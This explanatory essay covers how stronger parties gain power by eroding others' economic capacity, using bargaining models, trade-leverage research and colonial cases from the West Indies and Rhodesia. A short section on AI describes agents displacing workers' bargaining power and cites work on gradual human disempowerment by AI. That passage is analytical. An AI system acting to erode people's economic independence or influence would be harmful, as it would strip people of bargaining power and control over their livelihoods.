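# Disempowerment by eroding economic capacity, from colonial rule to AI

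## What does it mean to disempower someone by eroding their economic capacity?

A farmer who can feed his family from his own land can turn down a plantation owner who offers too little for a day's work. Once he has lost the land, he has to take the offer, find another employer or go hungry. The plantation owner, who may be no richer than before, can now get the farmer to do things he would earlier have refused.

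One party can gain power over another by reducing what the other can produce or earn without it. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied this in places as different as Caribbean sugar islands and blockaded ports. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to ask whether machines that do people's work could cause it on a much larger scale. The idea is easy to misuse, because bad harvests and fair competition also leave people with less, even when nobody is seeking power.

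### Capacity, dependence and power

Productive capacity is what a person, village, firm or country can make or earn with its own land, tools, skills, capital and organisation. Economic independence is narrower. It is the ability to secure a livelihood without the consent of one particular other party. The farmer with a field has both, but it is possible to have much of one and little of the other. An engineer whose rare skill only one company uses has a high productive capacity but very little independence from that company. A subsistence farmer may produce almost nothing for sale and still need nobody's permission to make a living.

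Both matter in a negotiation because they shape a party's outside option, which is what it gets from its best alternative if it refuses the deal. CORE Econ's *The importance of options outside of the game*, part of an online economics textbook, gives the example of Bunker, a metal producer whose emissions make life worse for its workers in the town of Kellogg. A worker who could have a quality of life of 50 by moving away will tolerate pollution until life in Kellogg drops below 50, and will then leave. Bunker therefore has to keep the worker at 50 or better, which economists call the participation constraint. In CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, life elsewhere improves from 50 to 80 and Bunker raises its offer from 51 to 81, even though the worker is no better at the job.

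This assumes that workers are free to leave. According to *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), most workers for much of history were not, because employers used force or the threat of it to make them accept work or its terms. In the paper's model, coercion acts on the participation constraint, the requirement that a job be at least as good for the worker as refusing it. Workers with better outside options are coerced less. Whips and evictions can thus serve the same purpose of making refusal worse. Poverty can have a similar effect without an employer coercing anyone. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) observed that in countries with high levels of poverty, most workers cannot afford to stay unemployed, so they take informal work with lower pay and hardly any social protection.

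Dependence is how much a party would lose if another party stopped dealing with it. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, traced it to two things: how much a person wants what the other party controls, and how easily the person could get it elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if he badly wants the house and no one else will finance it. A second willing lender reduces that dependence at once, even if the builder never borrows from it. Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and then set power equal to dependence:

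*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

On this account, power belongs to a relationship, so it makes little sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. The equation also holds in the other direction. A plantation owner whose cane is rotting in the field depends on the cutters, and they have power over him to that extent. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. He also insisted that power is a potential. A tenant may plan every decision around what the landlord could do, even if the landlord never makes a threat.

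In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party can restore the balance in four ways. It can learn to want less of what the stronger party offers, find another source for it, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others in the same position so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. Evicting a smallholder removes the other source of livelihood. Bringing in replacement workers breaks the coalition without taking anything the original workers own.

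A standard laboratory game shows how much it matters whether a person can be replaced. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and another, the responder, accepts or refuses. The responder's only power is to refuse, which leaves both with nothing. CORE Econ's *Property and power* explains that when experimenters add another responder who might accept instead, responders settle for lower offers because each is unsure what the other will do. Job applicants often face the same uncertainty about rival applicants.

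### Extraction, denial, displacement and reliance

People use words like "exploitation" and "economic domination" for at least four different things, which have different effects on the weaker party's capacity.

| | What the stronger party does | Example | Weaker party's productive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Takes part of what the weaker party produces | A landlord takes a third of every harvest | Can stay the same |
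| Denial | Stops the weaker party from producing | An army burns a village's crops | Falls |
| Competitive displacement | Wins the weaker party's customers with a cheaper or better product | A mill undersells a handloom weaver | Falls in that trade, and may recover in another |
| Reliance on one supplier | Becomes the only source of something the weaker party needs | A farmer switches to a seed that only one company sells | Can rise |

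Extraction and denial both make the victim poorer, but they give the stronger party opposite interests. A landlord who lives on a share of the harvest wants it to be large, while a planter who needs field hands may want his neighbours' harvests to fail. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, models the planter's case. In the model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail squatting smallholders because this makes life outside the plantation worth less. The paper examines the model using data on 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from 1838, the year of slave emancipation, to 1913. Some policies both extract and deny. A tax on smallholdings is extraction while the farmer can pay it, and becomes denial when he gives up the land.

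A handloom weaver loses her living whether soldiers smash her loom or a mill undersells her. In the second case she keeps her loom and her skill but can no longer earn much with them, so her productive capacity has still fallen. But her neighbours now pay less for shirts, and she may or may not find work that pays better than weaving did. Competitive displacement is this loss of capacity to a cheaper or better producer, whether or not anyone intends it. The category is less clear when the stronger party manipulates the market. For instance, a mill that sells below cost until the weaver quits, and then raises its price, is competing in form but has the same purpose as someone who breaks her loom.

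Reliance on one supplier differs from the others because the weaker party may be better off while the relationship lasts. The farmer with the bought seed harvests more than before, but one company can now stop the next planting. A single buyer can have the same kind of power. One example is Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe, which the economist Albert Hirschman discussed in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a general account of how countries might use trade to dominate others. Germany paid more than world market prices for the region's exports, so the exporters gained from the trade and had more to lose if it ended.

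Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a framework by David Yang and Ernest Liu for measuring how much influence a country can get by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, so a large economy is evidently not always hard to replace as a trading partner.

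### Three questions for every case

Three questions each need their own evidence: whether the weaker party's productive capacity fell, whether someone intended the fall, and whether the weaker party lost power as a result. People arguing about colonial trade, sanctions or automation often establish one of these points and assume the others.

Intent is the hardest to establish, partly because the word can cover both foreseeing harm and aiming at it. A mill owner may foresee that the weavers will lose their trade and carry on anyway. Deliberate erosion means reducing another party's productive capacity *in order to* gain power over it or better terms from it. Showing that the stronger party profited is not enough to establish this, because the mill owner profits too. One test is whether the stronger party would still have got what it wanted if the weaker party had escaped the damage. The mill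 owner would have sold just as much cloth if every weaver had found a better job. But a planter who evicted smallholders so that they would need plantation wages would have failed if they had all found equally good land beyond his reach.

Power can also grow without anyone intending it. Hirschman held that the conditions for it were "not necessarily brought about by any conscious policy at all". German trade had begun to turn towards central and south-eastern Europe before Hitler took office, he argued, because Germany and the countries there were all debtors with weak currencies. In this case, the weaker party became dependent although its economic capacity had not fallen and no one had at first intended the result. Such power can still do harm, because a later government can use the dependence that an earlier one created unintentionally.

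People can deliberately damage a country's economy and still gain little obedience from it. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States and other countries that had supported Israel in that month's war. Oil prices rose sharply, but support for Israel did not end.

Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect disappointments of this kind. Emerson thought that dependence in one part of life gives power in others: someone who needs another person's love and respect may follow that person into crime. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) shows that this does not follow for governments that trade with each other. The less dependent government can already use its advantage to get better terms of trade. If it also wants a political concession, it has to give some of those terms back, and the deal happens only if both sides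 prefer it to bargaining over trade alone. Similarly, the worker in Kellogg who earns 51 and could earn 50 elsewhere has almost nothing left to lose by leaving, so Bunker cannot also get his vote by threatening to dismiss him. It would have to pay him more first. Wagner's model assumes that both sides know what the other could get elsewhere, which real governments and workers often do not, so dependence may still give political influence, but anyone who claims that it does has to show it.

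Economic capacity and power can also change at different speeds. In Britain, labour productivity began to rise around the middle of the seventeenth century, but according to CORE Econ, wage earners gained the bargaining power to raise their pay substantially only in the middle of the nineteenth. Trade unions, the vote, and shifts in the supply of and demand for labour gave them that power. If rising capacity did not by itself bring power, it is at least an open question whether falling capacity takes power away where unions and voting rights survive.

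The words "as a result" also require that the economic loss caused the loss of power, and sometimes a third factor causes both. A people that loses a war may lose its land and its political rights in the same year, both because of the army that defeated it. The absence of protest is also not good evidence that people have kept their power. Emerson described a process he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the stronger party's demands stop hurting, and outsiders can mistake this for contentment.

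### The question about AI

An AI agent is software that can pursue a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it can make plans, adapt when outcomes are uncertain and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, doing things on the web or handing tasks to other agents. A company can therefore use agents for some of the work it would otherwise pay people to do. This affects people's power because most of them live on wages and have no land to fall back on. They can bargain over those wages because their employer needs the work done and other employers would hire them to do it. An agent that does the job cheaply weakens their position with all of these employers, since every employer can buy the same software. Like the extra responder in the laboratory game,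 the agent competes with the worker, but it doesn't need a wage to live on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports an early sign of weaker demand for workers in the United States. Listed companies whose share prices were more sensitive to growth in the use of AI agents later had slower growth in job advertisements, by 2.11 percent over six months for each standard deviation of exposure, though the wages in those advertisements did not fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader worry that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, possibly while remaining rich.

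## Why would a stronger party gain from making a weaker one less productive?

A stronger party gains from making a weaker one less productive when the increase in its own share outweighs the fall in the total to be divided. Its share can increase because a partner with nothing to fall back on may have to accept a smaller one. The total falls because a less productive partner has less to sell, can afford to buy less, and pays less in any rent or tax.

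### Splitting the difference

Suppose a planter and a farmer can together produce a harvest worth *S*. If they fail to agree, the planter can get *s* by other means and the farmer can get *w* from his own field. They have a reason to work together only if *S* is larger than *s* + *w*, and what they bargain over is the difference, *S* − *s* − *w*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed that a short list of conditions, such as treating both sides alike, singles out one division: the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If a pound is worth the same to both, each side gets its outside option plus half the difference. The planter therefore gets

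*s* + (*S* − *s* − *w*)/2 = (*S* + *s* − *w*)/2

and the farmer gets (*S* + *w* − *s*)/2. Every pound the farmer could earn alone costs the planter fifty pence, even if the farmer never goes off to earn it.

Let *S* be 100, *s* 20 and *w* 40. The planter gets 40 and the farmer 60. The planter is stronger only in the sense that he can interfere with the farmer's field but the farmer cannot interfere with his. Suppose he persuades a magistrate to evict the farmer, who can then produce only 10 on his own. The eviction also cuts the joint harvest to 90. The farmer's share falls to 40, and the planter's rises to 50 even though the harvest is smaller.

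| | *S* | *s* | *w* | Planter gets | Farmer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Eviction, harvest dips | 90 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Eviction, harvest collapses | 60 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| No eviction, a new mill | 130 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

The stronger party gains when joint output falls by less than the weaker party's outside option. In the table's first eviction, output falls by 10 and the farmer's outside option by 30, so the planter gains 10, half the difference. When the harvest collapses, output falls by 40 and the planter ends up worse off than if he had left the farmer alone. The same rule holds if the planter has more bargaining power, but his gain is larger. If he could take 80 percent of the difference, he would gain 16 from the first eviction. The gain must also cover what he pays for guards and legal fees.

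Some kinds of damage are therefore much more useful to the planter than others. Breaking the farmer's arm would reduce both what he can do in the cane and what he can grow at home, while taking his land reduces only what he can grow at home. The planter's ideal labourer is strong and skilled on the plantation and has no way of living anywhere else. The stronger party gains by destroying the weaker party's capacity to produce independently, which is also why the formula can help in judging intent.

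### Buying coercion

The eviction in the example was a given, but in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model the employer chooses how much coercion to pay for. He meets a worker who could get *u* elsewhere and spends an amount *g* on "guns", which include armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. He then offers a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The punishment cannot be a fine, because the worker owns nothing. A worker who refuses the contract still suffers *g* and ends up with *u* − *g*. A worker who accepts chooses a level of effort, *a*, which is the probability that the work succeeds.

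Each extra unit of guns lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit, because the worker now has a worse alternative. But he pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so on average the extra unit saves him *a*. He goes on buying guns until

cost of one more unit of *g* = *a*

Another unit of coercion saves the employer 0.5 if the work succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Effort and coercion are therefore complements. Guns are more useful to an employer who wants hard work, and they also make hard work cheaper to get. As a result, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, who wants less effort and so threatens less.

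In the model, an employer buys fewer guns (*g*) when a worker's outside option (*u*) improves. A worker who could do well elsewhere is expensive to keep, so the employer settles for less effort. He then pays the success wage less often, so each gun saves him less. The worker's welfare is exactly *u* − *g*, so a rise in *u* helps directly and also by lowering *g*. Taking away someone's field worsens their outside option, which makes further coercion a better investment.

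In the model, coercion always lowers the combined welfare of the employer and the worker. An extra unit of guns lowers the worker's welfare by a full unit, while the employer saves only *a*, which is less than one, and also has to pay for the guns. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and argued that slavery there may have been economically efficient. In the model, slaves can be highly productive even though coercion causes a net loss. If coercion is cheap enough, the worker is made to work so hard that the extra output is worth less than the added burden on the worker.

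Coercion by one employer also weakens other employers' workers, because someone who runs away may end up with another coercive employer. If the chance of this is γ, the worker's outside option is what free work pays minus γ/(1 − γ) times the average level of coercion. Each unit of average coercion therefore lowers the outside option by one unit if γ is 1/2, and by three if γ is 3/4. When one planter hires guards, his neighbours benefit too, and planters as a group have an interest in reducing workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that much coercion was collective, with employers in the American South using police and courts before and after the Civil War. Planters on the British sugar islands similarly lobbied for evictions.

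A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of output, so employers gain more from workers' effort and from the guns used to force it. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom should be more likely where labour is scarce. This fits the Caribbean, where Europeans introduced slavery to islands whose population had collapsed. But a shortage also raises wages in free work, which gives coerced workers a better alternative. Coercion increases only if the price of output rises by more than the value of that alternative.

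That condition may explain why serfdom developed differently in western and eastern Europe. After the Black Death, western serfs could leave for towns that needed them, and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, forced labour increased as the population fell, a change known as the "second serfdom". Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it plausible that western demand kept up the price of eastern farm goods, while eastern towns were too few and too weak to give serfs much of an alternative.

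The model assumes that each employer already controls a worker, so it leaves out competition for workers. That fits serfdom better than an ordinary job market. Workers in the model can also respond in ways that hurt the employer. Skills that are useful only to him lead to more coercion, so workers neglect them and may even sabotage his equipment. They instead develop skills that would help them elsewhere. The employer invests in whatever raises output by more than it improves the worker's chances of leaving.

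### Dependence between groups and states

The balance can shift without anyone making a threat. Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, who now has another playmate and slowly comes to dominate the other. In the formula, the new friendship raises *s*, which helps the stronger side exactly as much as an equal fall in *w*.

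A weaker party that a stronger one neglects can recover by finding other partners, which gives the stronger party a reason to interfere. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, applies this idea to states that control a chokepoint in a trade or financial network. These states have leverage only while their customers have no alternative, so they resist their customers' attempts to diversify.

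In his 1945 book, Hirschman described an "influence effect," by which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, recalls that the book received one brief summary in a political science journal and was then forgotten. Its revival has led researchers to try to measure what Hirschman described. He held that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could replace a lost partner, as buyer and as seller, but he and most of his successors used trade volume as a proxy.

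*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) calculates what share of its economic activity each of two countries would lose if trade between them stopped and their buyers and sellers turned to their remaining partners. The model covers 80 economies with 50 industries each, which gives 3,160 pairs of countries. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as large a share as the other, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. Belarus would lose over a tenth in a break with Russia. In the model, the United States is the more powerful side in all 79 of its relationships, and China is in all but one.

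Most of this reflects size, because the same lost dollars are a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Trade deficits explain almost none of it. The result is compatible with Yang and Liu's finding that the United States has less influence than its size would suggest, since a country can have less influence than expected and still have the advantage over every other country. The model holds prices fixed, so it describes the first shock, before new factories and suppliers appear. It also measures losses as shares of each economy, while the split-the-difference formula measures them in pounds. Shares are a better guide if a poor country fears losing a given sum more than a rich one does, and in that case the poor country will settle for less than half the difference.

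A dominant country can also add to this power deliberately. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a "hegemon", a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships. For example, a foreign firm that buys on credit from several suppliers could take the goods without paying, and each supplier's only protection is to refuse future orders. If the hegemon gets all of them to cut off a firm that cheats any one of them, cheating becomes much less attractive, the suppliers can safely deliver more, and the firm earns more. In return, the hegemon can demand higher prices, a political favour or a break with one of its rivals, and the firm will agree as long as it is still better off than without the arrangement.

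In this model, the hegemon's power begins as a benefit to the firms that submit to it. But the hegemon also chooses its demands to increase its future power, favouring actions that raise what firms earn by complying or lower what they would earn by refusing. In the planter's terms, either change widens the gap between *S* and *w*. Clayton and colleagues give the example of the United States encouraging foreign firms to rely on American financial institutions. These services become more useful as more firms use them, so each firm that joins makes it harder for the rest to manage without them. American pressure on European companies to drop equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei worked similarly, because a network with fewer users is also less attractive to countries that Washington could not pressure.

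The overall effect on the world economy is mixed. The hegemon makes new trade possible by enforcing contracts, but then distorts that trade in its own favour. A planner who cared about everyone would provide the same enforcement without the distortion.

Even ordinary gains from trade can produce this dependence. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024), countries specialise and buy from the largest, cheapest supplier, which makes them richer but leaves the alternatives small and expensive. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. They also find that a country's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of an input's entire supply. Having a modest second source in a few key industries would therefore protect a country much better than trading slightly less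 in everything.

### Bargains that change the next bargain

Many of the things people bargain over also affect how strong they will be the next time they bargain. A village that gives up its river meadow this year has less to fall back on when it bargains next year. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled this with two states dividing territory. In each round, one state demands a new division, and the other accepts or goes to war. War damages both states, and the winner takes all the territory. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round.

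In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The demanding state then takes a slice of

*c*(1 − *δ*)²

in every round, where *c* is what war would cost the other state and *δ* is the weight that state gives to the next round compared with this one. Suppose that war would cost it as much as the whole territory yields in one round, so that *c* is 1, and that *δ* is 0.9. The slice is then one percent of the territory. No single slice is worth a war, and a state that starts with half of the land has none left after 50 rounds. If territory had no effect on military strength, the demanding state would take ten percent at once and stop there. People resist more stubbornly when the thing at stake is a source of strength, and may still lose more of it in the end.

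Some of these sequences stop before one side has lost everything. If small gains in territory greatly improve the odds of winning, the larger state eventually takes all or nearly all of the territory. If such gains improve the odds only slightly, a shrinking state becomes more willing to fight, because it loses the benefits of its land faster than it loses strength. The two states then settle at a nearly even division. Fearon suggests that similar problems could arise between firms that divide a market, or between ethnic groups bargaining over a constitution.

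The stakes are different for a farmer and a planter, but the arithmetic is similar. In the table, an eviction that cut the harvest to 60 was a mistake for the planter. But if the harvest recovers to 90 after a year while the farmer's outside option stays at 10, the planter gets 35 in the first year, 5 less than before the eviction, and 50 in every later year. A stronger party that looks far enough ahead may therefore do damage that would leave it worse off in a single transaction, provided that the weaker party cannot rebuild its outside option.

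*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) describes the same sequence in trade between rival countries. Countries first settle their trade and build up their industries, and only then can a rival threaten a trade crisis. In such a crisis, shortages and lost export markets put political pressure on both governments, and the outcome depends partly on capacities that neither can change quickly.

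### When a productive partner is worth more

The new mill in the table helps the planter without weakening the farmer. It raises joint output by 30 and what the farmer could earn on his own by 10, since he can now sell flour as well as grain. The planter gets 50, the same as from the successful eviction, while the farmer gets 80 instead of 40. With a slightly better mill, eviction would be the worse choice even for a planter who cared nothing for the farmer. In general, the stronger party gains from an improvement that raises joint output by more than it raises the weaker party's outside option.

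Much of economic life meets this condition. Someone who learns to run a mill's machinery is worth more to its owner, but may be no better able to live without an employer. A ruler who takes a fifth of every harvest from subjects who cannot leave or rebel gains from any increase in the harvest. In Clayton and colleagues' framework, China's Belt and Road lending programme ties loans to trade, which gives borrowing governments more to lose from default and so lets them borrow more than they otherwise could. China can then ask for political concessions without needing to damage the borrower's economy, because the borrower has become more dependent even though it has more to invest.

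Even when eviction would benefit the planter, it wastes 10, and in principle the two sides could avoid that loss and share the savings. The farmer could keep his field and hand over 15 of his 60. He would then have 45 instead of 40, and the planter 55 instead of 50, so a planter who evicts anyway seems to be giving up 5 he could have had.

Neither man can easily bind himself to the agreement. If the planter waits until the harvest for his 15, the farmer still has a field worth 40 to fall back on and can insist on his old 60. If the farmer pays in advance, the planter can take the money and still call the magistrate next month to evict him. A court that enforced the agreement against both of them would solve the problem, and a long relationship might too, if each could punish the other for cheating. But the planter controls the magistrate, so the farmer has little reason to trust his promise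 not to evict.

Parties can sometimes avoid destruction even without binding promises. In Fearon's model, the states cannot promise restraint either, yet the stronger one gains territory gradually and without war as long as the territory can be divided finely enough and each small concession shifts their relative strength only slightly. War becomes possible when a small concession would shift it sharply, as giving up a mountain pass or the far bank of a river might. A state that would be defenceless afterwards may prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off if the stronger could promise to take nothing more. The economic equivalent would be a single concession that removes someone's last alternative.

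The same difficulty can reduce trade between countries. In Clayton and colleagues' framework, a hegemon cannot commit to the terms it will offer later, so its partners have to consider what it may demand once they depend on it. Small countries may protect themselves by buying less from it and more at home. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, each country can benefit from doing this, but trade and finance break up inefficiently when many do it without coordination. Countries would have less reason to reduce their dependence if they believed the hegemon's promise of restraint.

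The problem is most severe for rulers, because they could lose the power to enforce any deal. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) ask why some rulers have opposed growth even though it gives them more to tax. In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology, and the citizens then decide whether to replace him. If the technology had no effect on how hard he is to replace, he would always allow it, because he would have more revenue and citizens would have less reason to want him gone. But new industries may make him easier to replace by enriching his rivals. They may also create unrest in new places, so that an army that once knew where to expect trouble has to spread thinly across the country.

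The citizens could promise the ruler a share of the growth after he falls, but he has no reason to believe them because he would then have no way to collect it. Acemoglu and Robinson call the resulting incentive to block growth the political replacement effect. It comes from the fear of losing power, not just income. Britain's landed aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to stay in power.

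A ruler with strong competitors has to allow growth or be replaced by someone who will, and a fully secure ruler can allow it without fear. Rulers between these extremes, who hold power but might lose it, have the most reason to obstruct growth. Acemoglu and Robinson class the rulers of Britain and Germany as secure, and those of Russia and Austria-Hungary as fearful. According to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, the Austro-Hungarian state came to regard railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". By one set of estimates, Germany's industrial output per head rose from 15 to 85 percent of Britain's 1900 level between 1860 and 1913, while Russia's rose from 8 to 20 percent. These figures fit the model, though they would also fit other explanations for Russia's slow start.

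Blocking a railway is milder than burning a mill, because it stops other people's capacity from growing but leaves what they already have. A ruler who does this makes the same calculation as the planter, but about votes and armies instead of wages. His calculation changes much as the planter's does, when the lost output starts to harm him more than his subjects' weakness benefits him. Foreign enemies can bring this about, since a country without industry is easier to invade. Russia's elites at first opposed even railways, but industrialisation got under way after the country's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856. It brought unrest to the cities, as the elites had feared, and a revolution in 1905.

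## How did colonial governments and planters remove people's independent livelihoods?

Colonial governments and planters took away people's independent livelihoods mainly through the law. They kept land off the market, jailed squatters, taxed small farms more heavily than large ones, restricted where people could go and banned them from growing the most profitable crops. The best statistical evidence that such measures lowered wages comes from the British West Indies, where slavery finally ended on 1 August 1838.

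### The sugar islands after slavery

According to Dippel and colleagues, half or more of the freed people in many of the colonies had left the plantations by early autumn. Some bought small plots in the hills, and others squatted on abandoned estates or government-owned Crown land. Many returned by the spring because they could not find other work, but wages had risen sharply. Wages stayed high until about 1845 but had fallen back to their old level by 1848, because planters had learned to use the legislatures, courts and police they controlled.

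Planters could no longer use the whip, so they worsened workers' alternatives to plantation work (their "outside option"), the other part of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's coercion model. The economists Carvalho and Dippel point out that abolitionists in London closely watched how planters treated people on the plantations. The main way to cut wages was therefore to make life worse outside the plantations.

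*The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2016), an early version of their study of the islands, describes how planters made it hard for freed people to live off their own land. The Crown owned 83 percent of Trinidad and kept it off the market for decades. Other colonies sold Crown land only in large lots or at artificially high prices. Freed people could not legally pool their money to buy a plantation, and bankrupt planters came under pressure not to sell to smallholders. Those who did get land could face a higher tax bill on five acres than a planter did on 500. Jamaica's government repossessed 18,000 acres of smallholdings for unpaid taxes after 1869. Planters also opposed import duties on food, because the duties made smallholders' crops more profitable and so drew workers off the estates.

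Many workers still lived in cottages on the estates and grew food on plots nearby. They had expected to own both after emancipation. Planters instead used the cottages to keep workers on the estates. If a worker left mid-season or refused the hours required during the sugar harvest, the planter took back the cottage and destroyed the worker's crops. Those hours reached about 90 a week, just when workers needed to harvest their own food.

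In Jamaica, a family that moved onto an abandoned estate risked jail. Many magistrates were former plantation overseers, and they jailed trespassers so readily that even the governor, Edward Eyre, complained. The island had 10,000 squatters by 1844 and probably 40,000 by the mid-1860s. In 1865 the trial of a villager who had grazed animals on an abandoned estate set off the Morant Bay Rebellion, in which 600 people died.

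### Measuring what planters' power did to wages

The price of sugar fell by three-quarters between 1838 and 1913, but wages on the islands were not correlated with export prices, even though plantations were the main employers of wage labour. Dippel and colleagues explain this by two effects that cancelled out. Cheaper sugar lowered wages by reducing the demand for workers. But it also ruined many planters, and those who remained were less able to stop people from farming for themselves, which raised wages.

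To separate the two effects, they measure planters' power by the share of plantation crops in an island's exports, *N*. Their figures for wages and jailings come from the Blue Books, the statistical returns that each colony sent to London every year. The central estimate has this form:

ln(wage) = *βN* + island effect + year effect + error

The island effect removes permanent differences between islands, such as size, and the year effect removes whatever hit all of them at once, such as a fall in the world sugar price. With both removed, wages rose more on the islands where plantations declined more (*β* = −0.64). Plantation crops fell on average from 98 to 58 percent of exports, which on this estimate raised wages by about 30 percent. The same decline cut the jailing rate by 0.36 percentage points, when 1.1 percent of the population went to jail in an average year. Lower export prices alone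 would have reduced wages by up to 24 percent.

Causation could also run the other way, because if wages fell on an island for some unrelated reason, the cheap labour would keep plantations in business and strengthen the planters. The economists therefore used the islands' geography to find changes in planters' power that had nothing to do with the labour market. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, their column about the study, compares Barbados with neighbouring St Vincent. Barbados is low and flat enough to grow sugar everywhere, and plantations owned over 95 percent of it. In St Vincent sugar grew around the coast, and 70 percent of the island was Crown land, including a fertile interior that nobody farmed. This made no difference under slavery, but after 1838 people in St Vincent could move to Crown land, while the law stopped people in Barbados from even emigrating to another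 island.

Planters on hilly islands, where much of the land was unsuitable for sugar, needed more force to keep workers on the estates, and they relied on the British navy to put down revolts. But Britain was moving its forces to China and the Crimea, and its naval spending in the Caribbean fell from £600,000 in 1838 to £200,000 by 1870. This decline should have weakened planters most where they had a large interior to police. Dippel and colleagues therefore predict planters' power from the combination of naval spending and land unsuitable for sugar. They use naval spending in North America, because spending in the Caribbean may itself have depended on planters' influence in Parliament.

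Hurricanes provide a further test. A storm that destroyed a sugar mill could close a plantation for good, because at the new low sugar prices it was worth running an old mill but not building another. Estimates that rely on these outside shocks are larger than the simple estimates.

Hurricanes struck the Virgin Islands in 1848, 1852, 1867 and 1871. Planters were too deep in debt to rebuild, sugar exports stopped, and former slaves raised livestock on their own small plots. Dippel and colleagues report that within 20 years, wages relative to those in Barbados had risen to 2.7 times their earlier level. The jailing rate, which started at about 2 percent, fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to Barbados.

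The sample is only fourteen islands, but the results hold when any one island or decade is left out. Under the strictest correction for so few islands, the findings on wages and jailing are still statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the finding that discriminatory taxes fell along with planters' power narrowly misses that threshold.

It is harder to show that coercion was the cause. A failed plantation leaves empty land, so wages could have risen because people had more room to farm, even if magistrates had never jailed squatters. The VoxEU column attributes about three-quarters of the wage effect to changes in coercion, which leaves some room for this explanation, and the split is rough because the jailing figures include ordinary criminals. Every version of the study finds that wages rose as plantations lost power, but the size of the effect varies. In the column, halving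 the plantations' economic power raises wages by 60 percent, while the 2016 estimate implies a little under 40 percent. In the 2020 version, Dippel and colleagues add that formal farm employment shrank as wages rose. This supports their account, because if planters had simply wanted more workers, employment would have risen too.

Where planters lost control, people rebuilt alternatives to plantation work. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets*, the number of freeholds in Jamaica rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 111,957 in 1890. Smallholders and squatters increased their share of the island's exports from about a tenth in 1850 to 39 percent in 1890. Olivier (2018) finds that public investment in Jamaica rose significantly after direct British rule replaced the planters' assembly in 1866, and concludes that planters had manipulated such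 investment to influence wages.

### Land, taxes, passes and crops in settler Africa

Around 1900, land was plentiful in most of sub-Saharan Africa but workers were scarce. A European who obtained a thousand acres in Kenya or Rhodesia could do little with them alone, and the people nearby had their own fields. *Endogenous Processes of Colonial Settlement* (Frankema, Green and Hillbom, 2016) argues that taking land was therefore often a way of getting labour. The economist W. Arthur Lewis had described this motive in 1954, writing that plantation owners with influence in government are "often found engaged in turning the peasants off their lands" (quoted in VoxEU).

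Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, is the standard example. The British South Africa Company had come for gold, but in 1907 its directors announced that they had found no major reefs, and they turned to attracting white farmers. The colonial authorities had already decided in 1897 to create Native Reserves, and in 1909 they began charging rent to Africans who lived outside them, to get them to move in. By 1941, by one estimate, 62 of the 98 reserves had more people than their land could support, leaving families there little land for crops they could sell. African farm sales per head fell, and real wages hardly rose before the end of the Second World War.

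Lewis's model assumes that a poor economy starts with an unlimited supply of labour from subsistence farming. Giovanni Arrighi, an economist who taught in Rhodesia in the 1960s, argued influentially that Rhodesia had no such surplus when the settlers arrived, and that the state created one by moving Africans to poor, remote land and taxing them. Like the planter's eviction of the farmer, this left families with a worse alternative to working for others.

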